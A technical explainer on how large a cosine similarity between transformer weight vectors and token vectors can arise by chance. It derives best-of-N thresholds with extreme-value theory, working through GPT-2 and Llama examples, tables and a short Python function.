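# Chance baselines for cosine similarity in model weights, and how to tell a learned alignment from a random one

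## What is being compared, and why the best match misleads

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. In a language model, many of these numbers form lists with the same number of entries. Each list is a vector, with a direction and a length in a space that has one dimension per entry. Researchers often interpret a vector in the weights by searching for its nearest neighbor among vectors they already understand, such as the ones that stand for words, and they usually measure nearness by cosine similarity. A chance baseline is the cosine similarity that the same search would return if the vectors were unrelated. It is well above zero, because among tens of thousands of candidates at least one is always fairly near.

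### Directions and cosine similarity

A vector with three coordinates is an arrow in ordinary space. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so for a = (1, 2, 2) and b = (2, 1, 2) it is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each of these arrows has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4. Cosine similarity, or the cosine for short, is the dot product divided by both lengths. Here it is 8/9, or about 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives the same definition for any number of dimensions. The arrow c = (2, −2, 1) has a dot product of 2 − 4 + 2 = 0 with a, so their cosine is 0 and they are at right angles. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and −1 means the opposite direction.

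Making b ten times longer raises its dot product with a from 8 to 80 but leaves the cosine at 0.89. This matters because a language model scores each token with a dot product, which the post *LLM Basics* describes as the product of two lengths and a cosine. Luisto measured the token vectors in GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, and found that the middle half have lengths between 3.67 and 4.25. A token with a long vector and a cosine of 0.14 can therefore outscore one with a short vector and a cosine of 0.15.

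Cosines still suit a question about chance because they ignore lengths, which may be partly arbitrary. Halving the weights on a neuron's output and doubling those on its input often changes a network's behavior very little. A commenter raised this point under *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a post that ranks neurons by dot product, and its writers replied that the dot product is what affects the score. Both are right, because the cosine measures how closely two directions match, while the dot product comes closer to measuring the effect of that match.

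### The vectors inside a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector of d numbers for each position in the text. In the smallest GPT-2, d is 768. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

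Several kinds of vector in the weights have exactly d coordinates. Each token has an embedding vector, with which it enters the stream, and an unembedding vector, whose dot product with the final stream is the token's score. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of V = 50,257 tokens and uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. It also has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its read vector, applies a nonlinear function to get an activation, and adds its write vector, multiplied by that activation, to the stream. Many newer models have gated neurons, which have two read vectors each and multiply the two results (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*).

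Another kind of vector comes from outside the model. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These dictionary entries are called decoder directions. If the SAE is trained on the residual stream, they too have d coordinates, so we can take their cosine with a token vector or a neuron.

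Researchers disagree about whether cosines between learned vectors mean anything. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that they can be arbitrary. In some models, one can stretch a coordinate in one set of vectors and shrink it in the other, which changes the cosines within each set but leaves every dot product between the sets the same. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replied that the problem disappears when all vectors have length one. Transformer weights are an intermediate case. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior, and a rotation preserves all cosines. But the normalization layers of most transformers also stretch each coordinate by a learned scale, so the cosines depend on whether analysts fold that scale into the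 read and unembedding vectors.

### From nearest token to function

The inference at issue is that a neuron promotes token X because its write vector is closest to X. It rests on a short derivation in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). A neuron with write vector v and activation m adds mv to the stream x. This changes the score of token w, whose unembedding vector is e, from e·x to e·x + m(e·v). The score rises if m(e·v) is positive and falls if it is negative. Because the model exponentiates scores to get probabilities, the neuron multiplies the token's unnormalized probability by exp(m(e·v)). Probabilities must sum to one, so the token's final probability rises only if the token gains more than the vocabulary does on average. The factor e·v does not depend on the input, so all the tokens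 can be ranked for a neuron without running the model.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this reading from write vectors to all of a transformer's weights. In practice they keep only the few highest-scoring tokens, because a sorted list of 50,000 is too long to read. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, applied the method to 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in under ten seconds. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the same treatment of SAE decoder directions, with a "food" feature as its example. It also identifies the method's main weakness, which is the assumption that vectors deep inside the model use the same coordinates as the output vocabulary.

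The derivation holds for any v. Even a write vector filled with random numbers has a highest-scoring token, and a positive activation will raise that token's score. Someone who reports that a neuron promotes "dog" also means that training aligned the neuron's write vector with "dog", which the ranking alone cannot show.

### One random direction against many

We can compare one random direction in 768 dimensions with 10, 1,000 or 50,000 other random directions and keep the one that points most nearly the same way. The typical size of the largest signed cosine follows from an approximation for the largest of many normally distributed numbers, given in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

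| Random directions searched | Typical best cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 87° |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 83° |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | 81° |

The first direction is the same in every row. The best match improved because there were more candidates. In 768 dimensions, even the best match out of 50,000 is nearly perpendicular to the target.

Reading the best-matching tokens is a weak safeguard against mistaking a random alignment for a learned one. *Sam Marks's Shortform* lists the ten tokens nearest to each of three random vectors in GPT-2 Large. Two of the lists have no clear theme, but the third includes "determines", "distinguishes", "emphasizes", "consists" and "operates". Marks estimates that perhaps one random vector in five gives a list with a theme like that. Related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so a random direction that is close to one verb is likely to be close to others.

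Geva and colleagues measured this effect by having graduate students look at the 30 top tokens of each vector and mark any pattern that at least four tokens shared. In GPT-2, the students tied 37% of the top tokens of real write vectors to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In a second model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Real neurons' top tokens therefore fit a concept more often on average, but a reader with a single neuron and a single plausible list cannot tell whether the neuron is real or random.

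### Null models and p-values

A null model is an explicit description of what "chance" means. The simplest one for directions is the isotropic null, under which every direction is equally likely. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) shows that, under this null, the cosine between two vectors has mean zero and variance 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, and that over 99.7% of pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero. At d = 768, one standard deviation is 0.036 and three are 0.108.

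The cosine expected by chance is not always zero. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, by taking the cosine between whole matrices. For two randomly initialized heads of width 128 in a model of width 768, the expected value is 0.14. Token vectors depart from isotropy in a different way, by leaning toward a common direction. Luisto found an average cosine of 0.27 between pairs of GPT-2 token embeddings.

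The p-value of an observation is the probability that a null model would produce a value at least as large. It depends on how the researcher chose the observation. Suppose someone names one neuron and one token before looking at the weights, and finds a cosine of 0.15 at d = 768. Under the isotropic null, the p-value is about 0.000015, which is strong evidence. Now suppose that 0.15 is the best-match cosine, the largest of 50,000. It should be compared with other best matches, and about half of all random directions would have a best match at least that large. The three-deviation rule fails for the same reason. Of 50,000 random directions, about 66 have a cosine above 0.108 and about as many have one below −0.108.

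The number of candidates in a search is not always obvious. The work on the " an" neuron began with a token chosen in advance and the question of how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". The researchers swapped activations between two prompts, one neuron at a time, and found a neuron in layer 31 that accounted for half of the difference. They checked its write vector only afterwards and found that it had a very high dot product with " an". This is close to a single comparison, but the swap favors neurons that change the " an" score, and a high dot product is one way to change it, so the neuron is in part the best of the 5,120 in its layer. Later in the same post, they searched every neuron against every token for exclusive pairs. GPT-2 Large has about nine billion neuron-token pairs, and the best of nine billion must meet a far higher threshold than the best of 50,000. Davies fixed the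 token "dog" and searched for a matching neuron, so the number of candidates was the 458,752 neurons, not the size of the vocabulary.

A signed search keeps the largest positive cosine, while an absolute search also accepts vectors that point the opposite way. This doubles the opportunities for a chance match, but at this scale it raises the typical best match only from 0.153 to 0.158. An absolute search is often sensible because some neurons can have positive or negative activations. Davies found a "California" neuron by the positive match between its read weights and the token, but had to set its activation to a large negative value to make the model say "California".

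In 2009, neuroscience researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights and finds components of its activations that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. The more serious problem, according to the paper, is effects that survive the correction and still appear in random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, where the usual quality scores for SAEs often fail to distinguish a trained model from a random one.

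### Three separate questions

"Is this alignment real?" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

Is it larger than chance? A null model and an honest count of the candidates settle that.

A similarity above chance may still be ordinary for trained weights of this kind, because training leaves structure nearly everywhere. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored how strongly each attention head in GPT-2 connects to later heads and compared the scores with those from random rotations of the heads. On average, 47% of the pairs scored significantly above chance. That was too many to be useful, so Wang selected connections by a second standard, a null distribution fitted to the scores of comparable pairs in the same model.

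Weights alone cannot show whether a neuron affects what the model does, because a later layer may cancel what the neuron adds, or the neuron may hardly ever be active on real text. Testing for an effect requires intervening in the running model. When Davies forced the "dog" neuron to large positive values, the probability that Llama would complete "My favourite animal is" with "dog" rose above 0.9. With large negative values, it fell to zero.

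## How large a cosine chance produces

If every direction is equally likely (the isotropic null), the cosine between two vectors has an exact distribution that depends only on the number of dimensions, d. The distribution for the best match among N candidates follows from this one. In GPT-2 small, the token vector nearest to a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.156 with that direction.

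### The law for one pair

The cosine between a random unit vector and any other unit vector in d dimensions, whether fixed or also random, has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random unit vector. Rotating the whole space changes no angles, so the space can be rotated until the other vector points along the first axis and has coordinates (1, 0, 0, …). The cosine is the dot product of the two vectors, which is then the random vector's first coordinate.

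Only one of the two vectors has to be random, so an analyst can compare a trained neuron with random tokens without assuming anything about the neuron. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) uses the same symmetry for best matches, where the vector being matched can have any distribution as long as the candidates are random and independent of it.

*Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) shows that the typical size of the coordinate follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to one. No axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 1/√d. With 384 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.051, or about 3 degrees on either side of a right angle. The expected cosine is 0, not 1/√d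 as Luisto states, and the expected absolute cosine at d = 768 is about 0.029.

The standard deviation describes ordinary pairs. A best match is an extreme, and its size depends on how quickly large cosines become rare, which requires the full density. *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem* (2023) obtains it from a short geometric argument. On an ordinary globe, the points at height t along the axis form a circle of latitude with radius √(1−t²). On a sphere in d dimensions, the matching set has d−2 dimensions, so its size is proportional to the radius raised to the power d−2. A thin belt between t and t + dt lies at a slant to the axis, which widens it by a factor of 1/√(1−t²). Multiplying the two gives

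density of the cosine at t ∝ (1−t²)^((d−3)/2).

In three dimensions the exponent is zero, and every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. At d = 768 the exponent is 382.5. The radius of the belt at t = 0.15 is only 1.1% smaller than at the equator, but the formula raises the ratio of the two radii to the power 765, so cosines near 0.15 are about 6,000 times rarer than cosines near 0.

The constant in front is Γ(d/2) / (√π · Γ((d−1)/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) gives the equivalent density for the angle θ, which is the same constant times (sin θ)^(d−2). After rescaling, this density is already very close to a normal curve at five dimensions. It can still differ from the normal in the far tail, where best matches lie, so calculating with the exact distribution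 is safer.

### Tail probabilities

Let P(t) be the probability that a random pair has an absolute cosine of at least t. This equals the share of the sphere's surface covered by two caps, one centered on the fixed vector and one on its opposite.

A formula for P follows from the usual way of generating a random direction. This method, which *Memory vectors for similarity search in high-dimensional spaces* (2014) also uses, draws d independent numbers G₁, …, G_d from a standard normal distribution and divides the resulting vector by its Euclidean length. The squared cosine with the first axis is G₁² / (G₁² + … + G_d²), which follows a beta distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with parameters 1/2 and (d−1)/2. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) uses this result to derive the density of the absolute cosine.

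One minus the squared cosine follows the same distribution with the parameters swapped. The absolute cosine is at least t exactly when one minus its square is at most 1−t², so

P(t) = I at 1−t², with parameters (d−1)/2 and 1/2,

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which is simply the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution. Most statistical software includes it. A signed search counts only one of the two caps, so its tail probability is half of P(t) for any t from 0 to 1, as *Joint Source-Channel Coding of Gaussian Sources over Block Erasure Channels* (2026) derives by integrating the density. Some papers write the signed law in another form. In *Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026), for example, (cosine + 1)/2 follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to (d−1)/2. The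 two forms describe the same distribution.

For calculation, a third form is the most convenient. If c is the cosine, then

T = c · √(d−1) / √(1−c²)

follows Student's t-distribution with d−1 degrees of freedom. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) proves this from the same normal draws: T is one normal number divided by the root mean square of the d−1 others, which is the definition of a t variable. Solving for c gives c = T / √(T² + d − 1), so anyone who can look up a t value can turn it into a cosine. Library functions also avoid a numerical trap. When Luisto tried to evaluate a gamma-function formula directly at d = 768, the calculation overflowed in Python.

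T is also the statistic for testing a correlation coefficient. A correlation is the cosine between two lists of numbers after subtracting each list's mean, which removes one dimension. A correlation over n observations therefore behaves like a cosine in n−1 dimensions. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) accordingly gives the squared correlation of two independent normal variables a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n−2)/2.

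Wang checked the law by simulation in 3, 8 and 768 dimensions. Wang found no departure from it using a standard goodness-of-fit test, and the first four moments agreed to four decimal places. Wang also tabulated exact tail probabilities at d = 768. Multiplying each probability by 50,257 gives the expected number of random tokens beyond that cosine.

| Absolute cosine | Probability for one pair | Expected number among 50,257 |
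|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0011 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0000001 |
| 0.30 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000000000001 |

Raising the cosine threshold from 0.15 to 0.20 makes a chance match more than 1,300 times rarer. A random match somewhere in the vocabulary is likely at 0.15 but would be surprising at 0.20.

### The best of N

Suppose a search takes N independent random candidates and keeps the one with the largest absolute cosine. The best match is below t only if all N candidates are. Each is below t with probability F(t) = 1 − P(t), so the best match is below t with probability exactly F(t)^N. If the search keeps the largest signed cosine instead, F(t) = 1 − P(t)/2.

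Any percentile follows by setting F(t)^N to the desired value. For the median, (1−P)^N = 1/2. Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1−P) = −ln 2, and because P is tiny, ln(1−P) is almost exactly −P. The median best match is therefore the t at which

N · P(t) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The 95th percentile, which a random search exceeds one time in twenty, is the t at which

N · P(t) = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.0513.

The product N · P is the expected number of candidates beyond t. When t is at the median, a random search finds 0.69 candidates beyond it on average, and when t is at the 95th percentile, it finds about 0.05. With 50,257 tokens, the error from replacing ln(1−P) with −P is far too small to show in three decimal places.

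The exponent N is valid only if the candidates are independent, but real tokens resemble one another. Even without independence, the probability that at least one cosine exceeds t is at most N · P(t), as long as each cosine on its own follows the distribution for a single pair.

Statisticians met this problem earlier, when genetics began to produce data with far more variables than observations. They call the largest correlation between an outcome and a set of irrelevant variables the maximum spurious correlation. It approaches 1 as the number of variables grows while the number of observations stays fixed. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) describes a model that used 25 gene-expression measurements selected from 47,292, and whose fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome. The paper proposes comparing such a figure with the 90th or 95th percentile of the best correlation that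 an equally wide search would find in noise. Selecting 25 variables together can produce a higher correlation by chance than selecting one, so it needs its own chance distribution. A search for the nearest token is simpler because it selects only one candidate.

### A chance threshold for GPT-2 small

A chance threshold is the value that the best-match cosine exceeds with a stated small probability α under the null model. The calculation for an absolute search with d = 768, N = 50,257 and α = 0.05 has four steps.

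1. Count the candidates that the search could have returned. For one neuron against the whole vocabulary, N is 50,257.
2. Divide −ln(1−α) by N. The result, 0.0513 / 50,257 = 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, is the tail probability that each candidate may have.
3. Find the T that a t variable with d−1 = 767 degrees of freedom exceeds in absolute value with that probability. It is 4.928. For a signed search, use the T that the variable exceeds in the positive direction only.
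4. Convert T to a cosine: 4.928 / √(4.928² + 767) = 4.928 / 28.13 = 0.175.

Setting α to 0.5 gives the median. The allowed tail probability becomes 0.693 / 50,257 = 1.38 × 10⁻⁵, T is 4.376, and the cosine is 4.376 / 28.04 = 0.156.

A few lines of Python do the same for any search. The code uses the exact tail probability instead of the logarithmic approximation, so it also works when N is small.

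```python
from math import expm1, log1p, sqrt
from scipy.stats import t

def chance_threshold(d, N, alpha=0.05, signed=False):
    p = -expm1(log1p(-alpha) / N)
    T = t.isf(p if signed else p / 2, d - 1)
    return T / sqrt(T * T + d - 1)
```

For GPT-2 small, the results are as follows.

| Search | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair named in advance, absolute | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
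| Best of 50,257, signed | 0.151 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Best of 50,257, absolute | 0.156 | 0.175 | 0.186 |

The median best match is more than four times the single-pair standard deviation of 0.036. The average best match is about 0.002 higher than the median because occasional large values raise it.

Best matches also vary little between random directions. The 5th percentile of the absolute best match is 0.144, so 90% of random directions have a best match with an absolute cosine between 0.144 and 0.175. If a neuron's best match were only 0.10, it would fall well below this range, and the isotropic null would describe that neuron and vocabulary poorly.

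The same formulas turn an observed best match into a p-value. Suppose a neuron's closest token has an absolute cosine of 0.18. For a single pair, P(0.18) is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, but this match is the best of 50,257 tokens, so the p-value is about 50,257 times larger, or 0.025. That is evidence against chance about as strong as a fair coin landing heads five times in a row.

A threshold of 0.175 holds for one neuron that the researcher chose without looking at its cosines. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, and if all of them were random, about 1,840 would have a best match above 0.175. When scanning every neuron, N is therefore the number of neuron-token pairs. The threshold also assumes, as the isotropic null does, that directions are evenly spread, but GPT-2's token vectors are not.

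### Why three standard deviations is not enough

Several recent papers compare cosines with a multiple of 1/√d, most often 3/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* defends three standard deviations, or 0.108 at d = 768, as a "significance criterion" for high-dimensional embeddings. This is a strict test for a pair chosen in advance.

Researchers have mostly used the rule this way. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, compares directions for two value scales in three models with 4,096 dimensions, where the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.0156. Five of the six cosines lie within two standard deviations of zero. The sixth, between two Russian fine-tuned models, is 0.296, or 18.9 standard deviations. That is too large to attribute to chance after any plausible correction for six comparisons, though the two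 models may have inherited the shared direction from a common base model.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies a similar test to steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. It treats an absolute cosine above 0.05 as more than three standard deviations from zero for models with 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions. The claim holds at 4,096 dimensions, where 0.05 is 3.2 standard deviations. At 2,560 it is only 2.5, and a random pair exceeds it about one time in 90. This error doesn't affect the paper's main comparisons, where only cosines of 0.30 or more count as alignment.

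The rule fails for the best match found by a search, even a small one. At d = 768, a random pair passes with probability 0.00265. The chance that at least one random candidate passes is therefore about 5% with 19 candidates and one half with about 260. Among 50,257 random tokens, about 133 would pass.

If the tokens were random and independent, the probability that none of the 50,257 would pass a threshold of three standard deviations is about 10⁻⁵⁸. A researcher who used this threshold to decide whether a neuron has a matching token would therefore find one for every neuron, including neurons filled with random numbers. The threshold would also fail to separate strong matches from weak ones, because more than a hundred tokens would pass by chance alongside any real match.

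The single-pair threshold is too strict for an average, although it is too lenient for a maximum. The *Relevance Supervision* paper also applies it to the mean cosine over many pairs of vectors, where each vector is the difference between an AI-written passage and its human-written counterpart. If the vectors were random, the mean of M pairwise cosines would have a standard deviation of 1/√(dM). For 100 pairs at d = 768 that is 0.0036, so a mean of 0.05 would be far outside the chance range even though it is well below the single-pair threshold of 0.108. The paper treats the random-vector range mainly as an idealized reference, since real embeddings are not evenly spread, and adds a second check that randomly flips the signs of the observed differences.

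The right multiple depends on the number of candidates searched, so replacing three with a larger fixed number would not solve the problem. At d = 768, the 95th percentile of the largest absolute cosine is 4.0 standard deviations for 1,000 random candidates, 4.9 for 50,257 and 5.4 for a million.

### How the threshold moves with width and with the number of candidates

The size of a chance cosine depends more on the model's width than on its vocabulary size. In the next table, N stays at 50,257 and d takes the widths that Luisto lists for well-known models. All values are for an absolute search. The Llama models have vocabularies of other sizes, so their rows show only the effect of width.

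| Width d | Example | Three standard deviations | Median best match | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | GPT-2 small | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.175 |
| 1,280 | GPT-2 Large | 0.084 | 0.121 | 0.136 |
| 1,600 | GPT-2 XL | 0.075 | 0.108 | 0.122 |
| 4,096 | Llama 2 7B | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
| 8,192 | Llama 2 70B | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| 12,288 | GPT-3 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.044 |

For a fixed N, the t value in the recipe hardly changes with d, going from 4.93 at 768 dimensions to 4.89 at 12,288. The threshold is therefore close to 4.9/√d, and making the model four times wider cuts it in half.

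The same cosine can therefore mean different things in different models. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, about 280 tokens would have an absolute cosine above 0.10 with any given direction if the token vectors were random. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and the same vocabulary, only about seven in a million random directions would have a cosine that large with even one token. A researcher who used GPT-2 small's threshold of 0.175 on the wider model would dismiss many alignments that are too large to be due to chance.

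The number of candidates has a much weaker effect. The next table keeps d at 768.

| Candidates N | Median best match | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.145 |
| 10,000 | 0.143 | 0.164 |
| 100,000 | 0.161 | 0.180 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.178 | 0.195 |

Searching ten times as many candidates requires a tail probability ten times smaller, but the tail falls so steeply that the threshold rises only slightly. For small t, the factor (1−t²)^(d/2) is close to exp(−dt²/2), so making it ten times smaller requires raising t² by 2 · ln 10 / d, which is 0.006 at d = 768. Each tenfold increase in N therefore adds roughly the same amount to the square of the threshold, and a shrinking amount to the threshold itself. In the table, the first tenfold step raises the 95th percentile by 0.020 and the last by 0.015. Even for the 623 million pairs of neurons that Wang compared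 in GPT-2 small, the 95th percentile is only 0.231.

The threshold grows slowly with N, so N need not be exact. An error of a factor of ten in N moves the GPT-2 threshold by about 0.016. But treating the best of 50,257 pairs as if it were one pair named in advance lowers the threshold from 0.175 to 0.071.

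## Extreme-value formulas and when the shortcuts fail

The exact calculation gives the chance level for one search at a time, while a formula shows how that level depends on d and N. The usual formula is √((2 ln N)/d), which has appeared in hundreds of books and papers, according to *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*. It is about 8% too high for GPT-2 small, and when d is small it can give a cosine above 1. Better formulas come from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest of many draws.

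### The shapes that maxima approach

The average of many independent draws follows a bell curve almost regardless of their distribution. Similarly, the largest of N draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, usually approaches one of three standard distributions as N grows. Only the upper tail of the individual draws' distribution determines which one.

If N·P(t) is the expected number of draws above t, the probability that no draw is above t is close to exp(−N·P(t)). If the tail near the maximum shrinks by the same factor with every equal step upward, N·P is e^(−x) in suitable units, and the largest draw has the distribution function exp(−e^(−x)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which describes the maximum of many normally distributed numbers. If the draws instead have an upper limit, and the tail shrinks as a power k of the distance s to that limit, the distribution function is exp(−s^k) in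 suitable units, which is the Weibull type. The third type, the Fréchet, requires a tail with no upper limit, so it cannot arise from cosines.

Cosines cannot exceed 1, and their density falls to zero there as a power of the distance from 1, so in any fixed number of dimensions the distribution of their maximum approaches the Weibull type as the number of cosines grows. In GPT-2 small, however, the best of 50,257 random matches is near 0.16, far below 1. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics* covers both cases with one formula. The square of the best match, suitably rescaled, has a distribution function close to exp(−(1−x/k)^k), where k = (d−1)/2. This is a Weibull distribution for every finite d, but it approaches a Gumbel distribution as k grows, because (1−x/k)^k approaches e^(−x). For GPT-2 small, k is 383.5 and these two expressions are almost equal, at 0.3674 and 0.3679 when x = 1.

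### The closest pair among n random vectors

Cai and colleagues studied the smallest angle among all pairs of n independent random unit vectors. With d fixed, the probability that two random vectors lie within a small angle θ is proportional to θ^(d−1), because a small cap on a sphere is nearly flat. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the smallest angle shrinks like n^(−2/(d−1)). The probability that it exceeds x · n^(−2/(d−1)) tends to

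exp(−K · x^(d−1)), with K = Γ(d/2) / (4√π · Γ((d+1)/2)),

which is of the Weibull type. In three dimensions K is 1/8. For 1,000 random points on the Earth's surface, the median distance between the closest two is therefore about 15 kilometers.

This law treats the spherical cap around each vector as flat, so it is accurate only when there are so many vectors that the closest two are almost parallel. It described the smallest angle poorly when Cai and colleagues simulated 50 vectors in 30 dimensions. The law gives a median of 48 degrees, while applying the exact distribution for one pair to all 1,225 pairs gives 56.

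If d grows along with n, the smallest angle between any two vectors depends on the ratio (ln n)/d. When the ratio tends to zero, the smallest angle tends to 90 degrees, so even the closest two vectors become nearly perpendicular. When it tends to a positive constant β, the largest cosine tends to √(1−e^(−4β)), which is strictly between 0 and 1. When it tends to infinity, the smallest angle tends to zero. This is plausible because the space has 2^d orthants, the regions in which each coordinate keeps a fixed sign. A set of vectors that grows more slowly than exponentially in d leaves most orthants empty, while one that grows faster puts many vectors in each.

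Language models are close to the first case. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical vocabularies of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical widths of 768 to 8,192. The ratio (ln V)/d is therefore between about 0.001 and 0.015, and in GPT-2 small it is 0.014. A ratio of 1 at d = 768 would require a vocabulary of about 10³³³ tokens.

In this regime the limit is Gumbel. If max is the largest signed cosine over all pairs, Cai and colleagues' theorem states that −d · ln(1−max²) − 4 ln n + ln ln n has the limiting distribution function exp(−e^(−y/2) / (4√(2π))). For small cosines, −ln(1−max²) is nearly max², but substituting max² gives the unshifted Gumbel limit only if ln n is small compared with √d. Cai and Jiang (2011) proved this in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* for a random matrix's coherence, which is the largest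 absolute cosine or correlation between any two of its columns. If (ln n)/√d tends to a constant α, the distribution of d·max² shifts down by 8α². For GPT-2 small's vocabulary, α is 0.39, so the shift is 1.2. This lowers the median for the closest pair from 0.224 to 0.220, while the exact median is 0.221.

### One vector against N candidates

A search for the token nearest to one neuron involves N cosines that share a vector, and its limit takes only a few lines to derive. When d is large, the cosine times √d is close to a standard normal number. The probability that such a number exceeds a large x in absolute value is approximately

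√(2/π) · e^(−x²/2) / x.

Write the threshold as x² = 2 ln N − ln ln N + y. The exponential e^(−x²/2) becomes √(ln N) · e^(−y/2) / N, and the x in the denominator is close to √(2 ln N). After multiplying by N, both N and ln N cancel:

N · P = e^(−y/2) / √π.

The probability that no candidate passes the threshold is exp(−N·P). For the largest absolute cosine, d·max² − 2 ln N + ln ln N therefore has the limiting distribution function

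exp(−e^(−y/2) / √π).

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* gives the same limit for the largest correlation between an outcome and p irrelevant variables. It describes this geometrically as the smallest angle between the north pole and p random points on a sphere. Searching for the largest signed value instead of the largest absolute value halves the tail probability, so √π becomes 2√π.

Setting the distribution function to one half gives y = −0.41, so the median of d·max² is about 2 ln N − ln ln N − 0.41. For GPT-2 small that is 21.65 − 2.38 − 0.41 = 18.86. Dividing by 768 and taking the square root gives a median of 0.157, compared with an exact value of 0.156. For the 95th percentile, the formula gives 0.177 and the exact value is 0.175.

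### One against many, or all pairs

The formula for all pairs among n vectors is the same, with N replaced by the number of pairs, n(n−1)/2. Twice the logarithm of that number is about 4 ln n − 1.39, so the leading term changes from 2 ln N to 4 ln n. The leftover constants change 1/√π to 1/√(8π), which is the constant in Cai and Jiang's limit for absolute cosines.

Cai and Jiang proved that the cosines of any two of these pairs are independent, although three together may not be, because pairs can share vectors. For example, if a is very close to both b and c, then b and c must be close to each other. Pairwise independence is enough for the number of very close pairs to behave almost like a count of independent rare events. For 50,257 vectors, the error bound in Cai and colleagues' proof is below 0.0002 in probability at the median.

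Confusing the two counts leads to false positives or missed matches. The 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 small form 1.26 billion pairs, and if the vectors were random, the closest pair would typically have an absolute cosine of 0.221. Applying the one-neuron threshold of 0.175 to all these pairs would produce about 1,290 false positives on average. Conversely, a researcher who tested one neuron with the formula for all pairs, √(4 ln V/d), would get a threshold of 0.237 and dismiss a match of 0.20, even though a random direction reaches 0.20 in only about one in a thousand searches.

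Some searches compare every member of one set with every member of another. Wang's search of GPT-2 small, for example, covers 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, with 3,072² neuron pairs each, for a total of 623 million comparisons. The leading term for these searches is still 2 ln N.

### Four approximations to one tail

The usual formulas differ in how they simplify the tail probability for one pair. For an absolute cosine well above 1/√d, this probability is close to

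P(t) ≈ (1−t²)^k / (A·t),

where k = (d−1)/2 and A = k · B(1/2, k). B is the beta function, and A is close to √(πd/2), or 34.7 for GPT-2 small. At the median best match N·P(t) = ln 2, which gives

1 − t² = (A · t · ln 2 / N)^(1/k).

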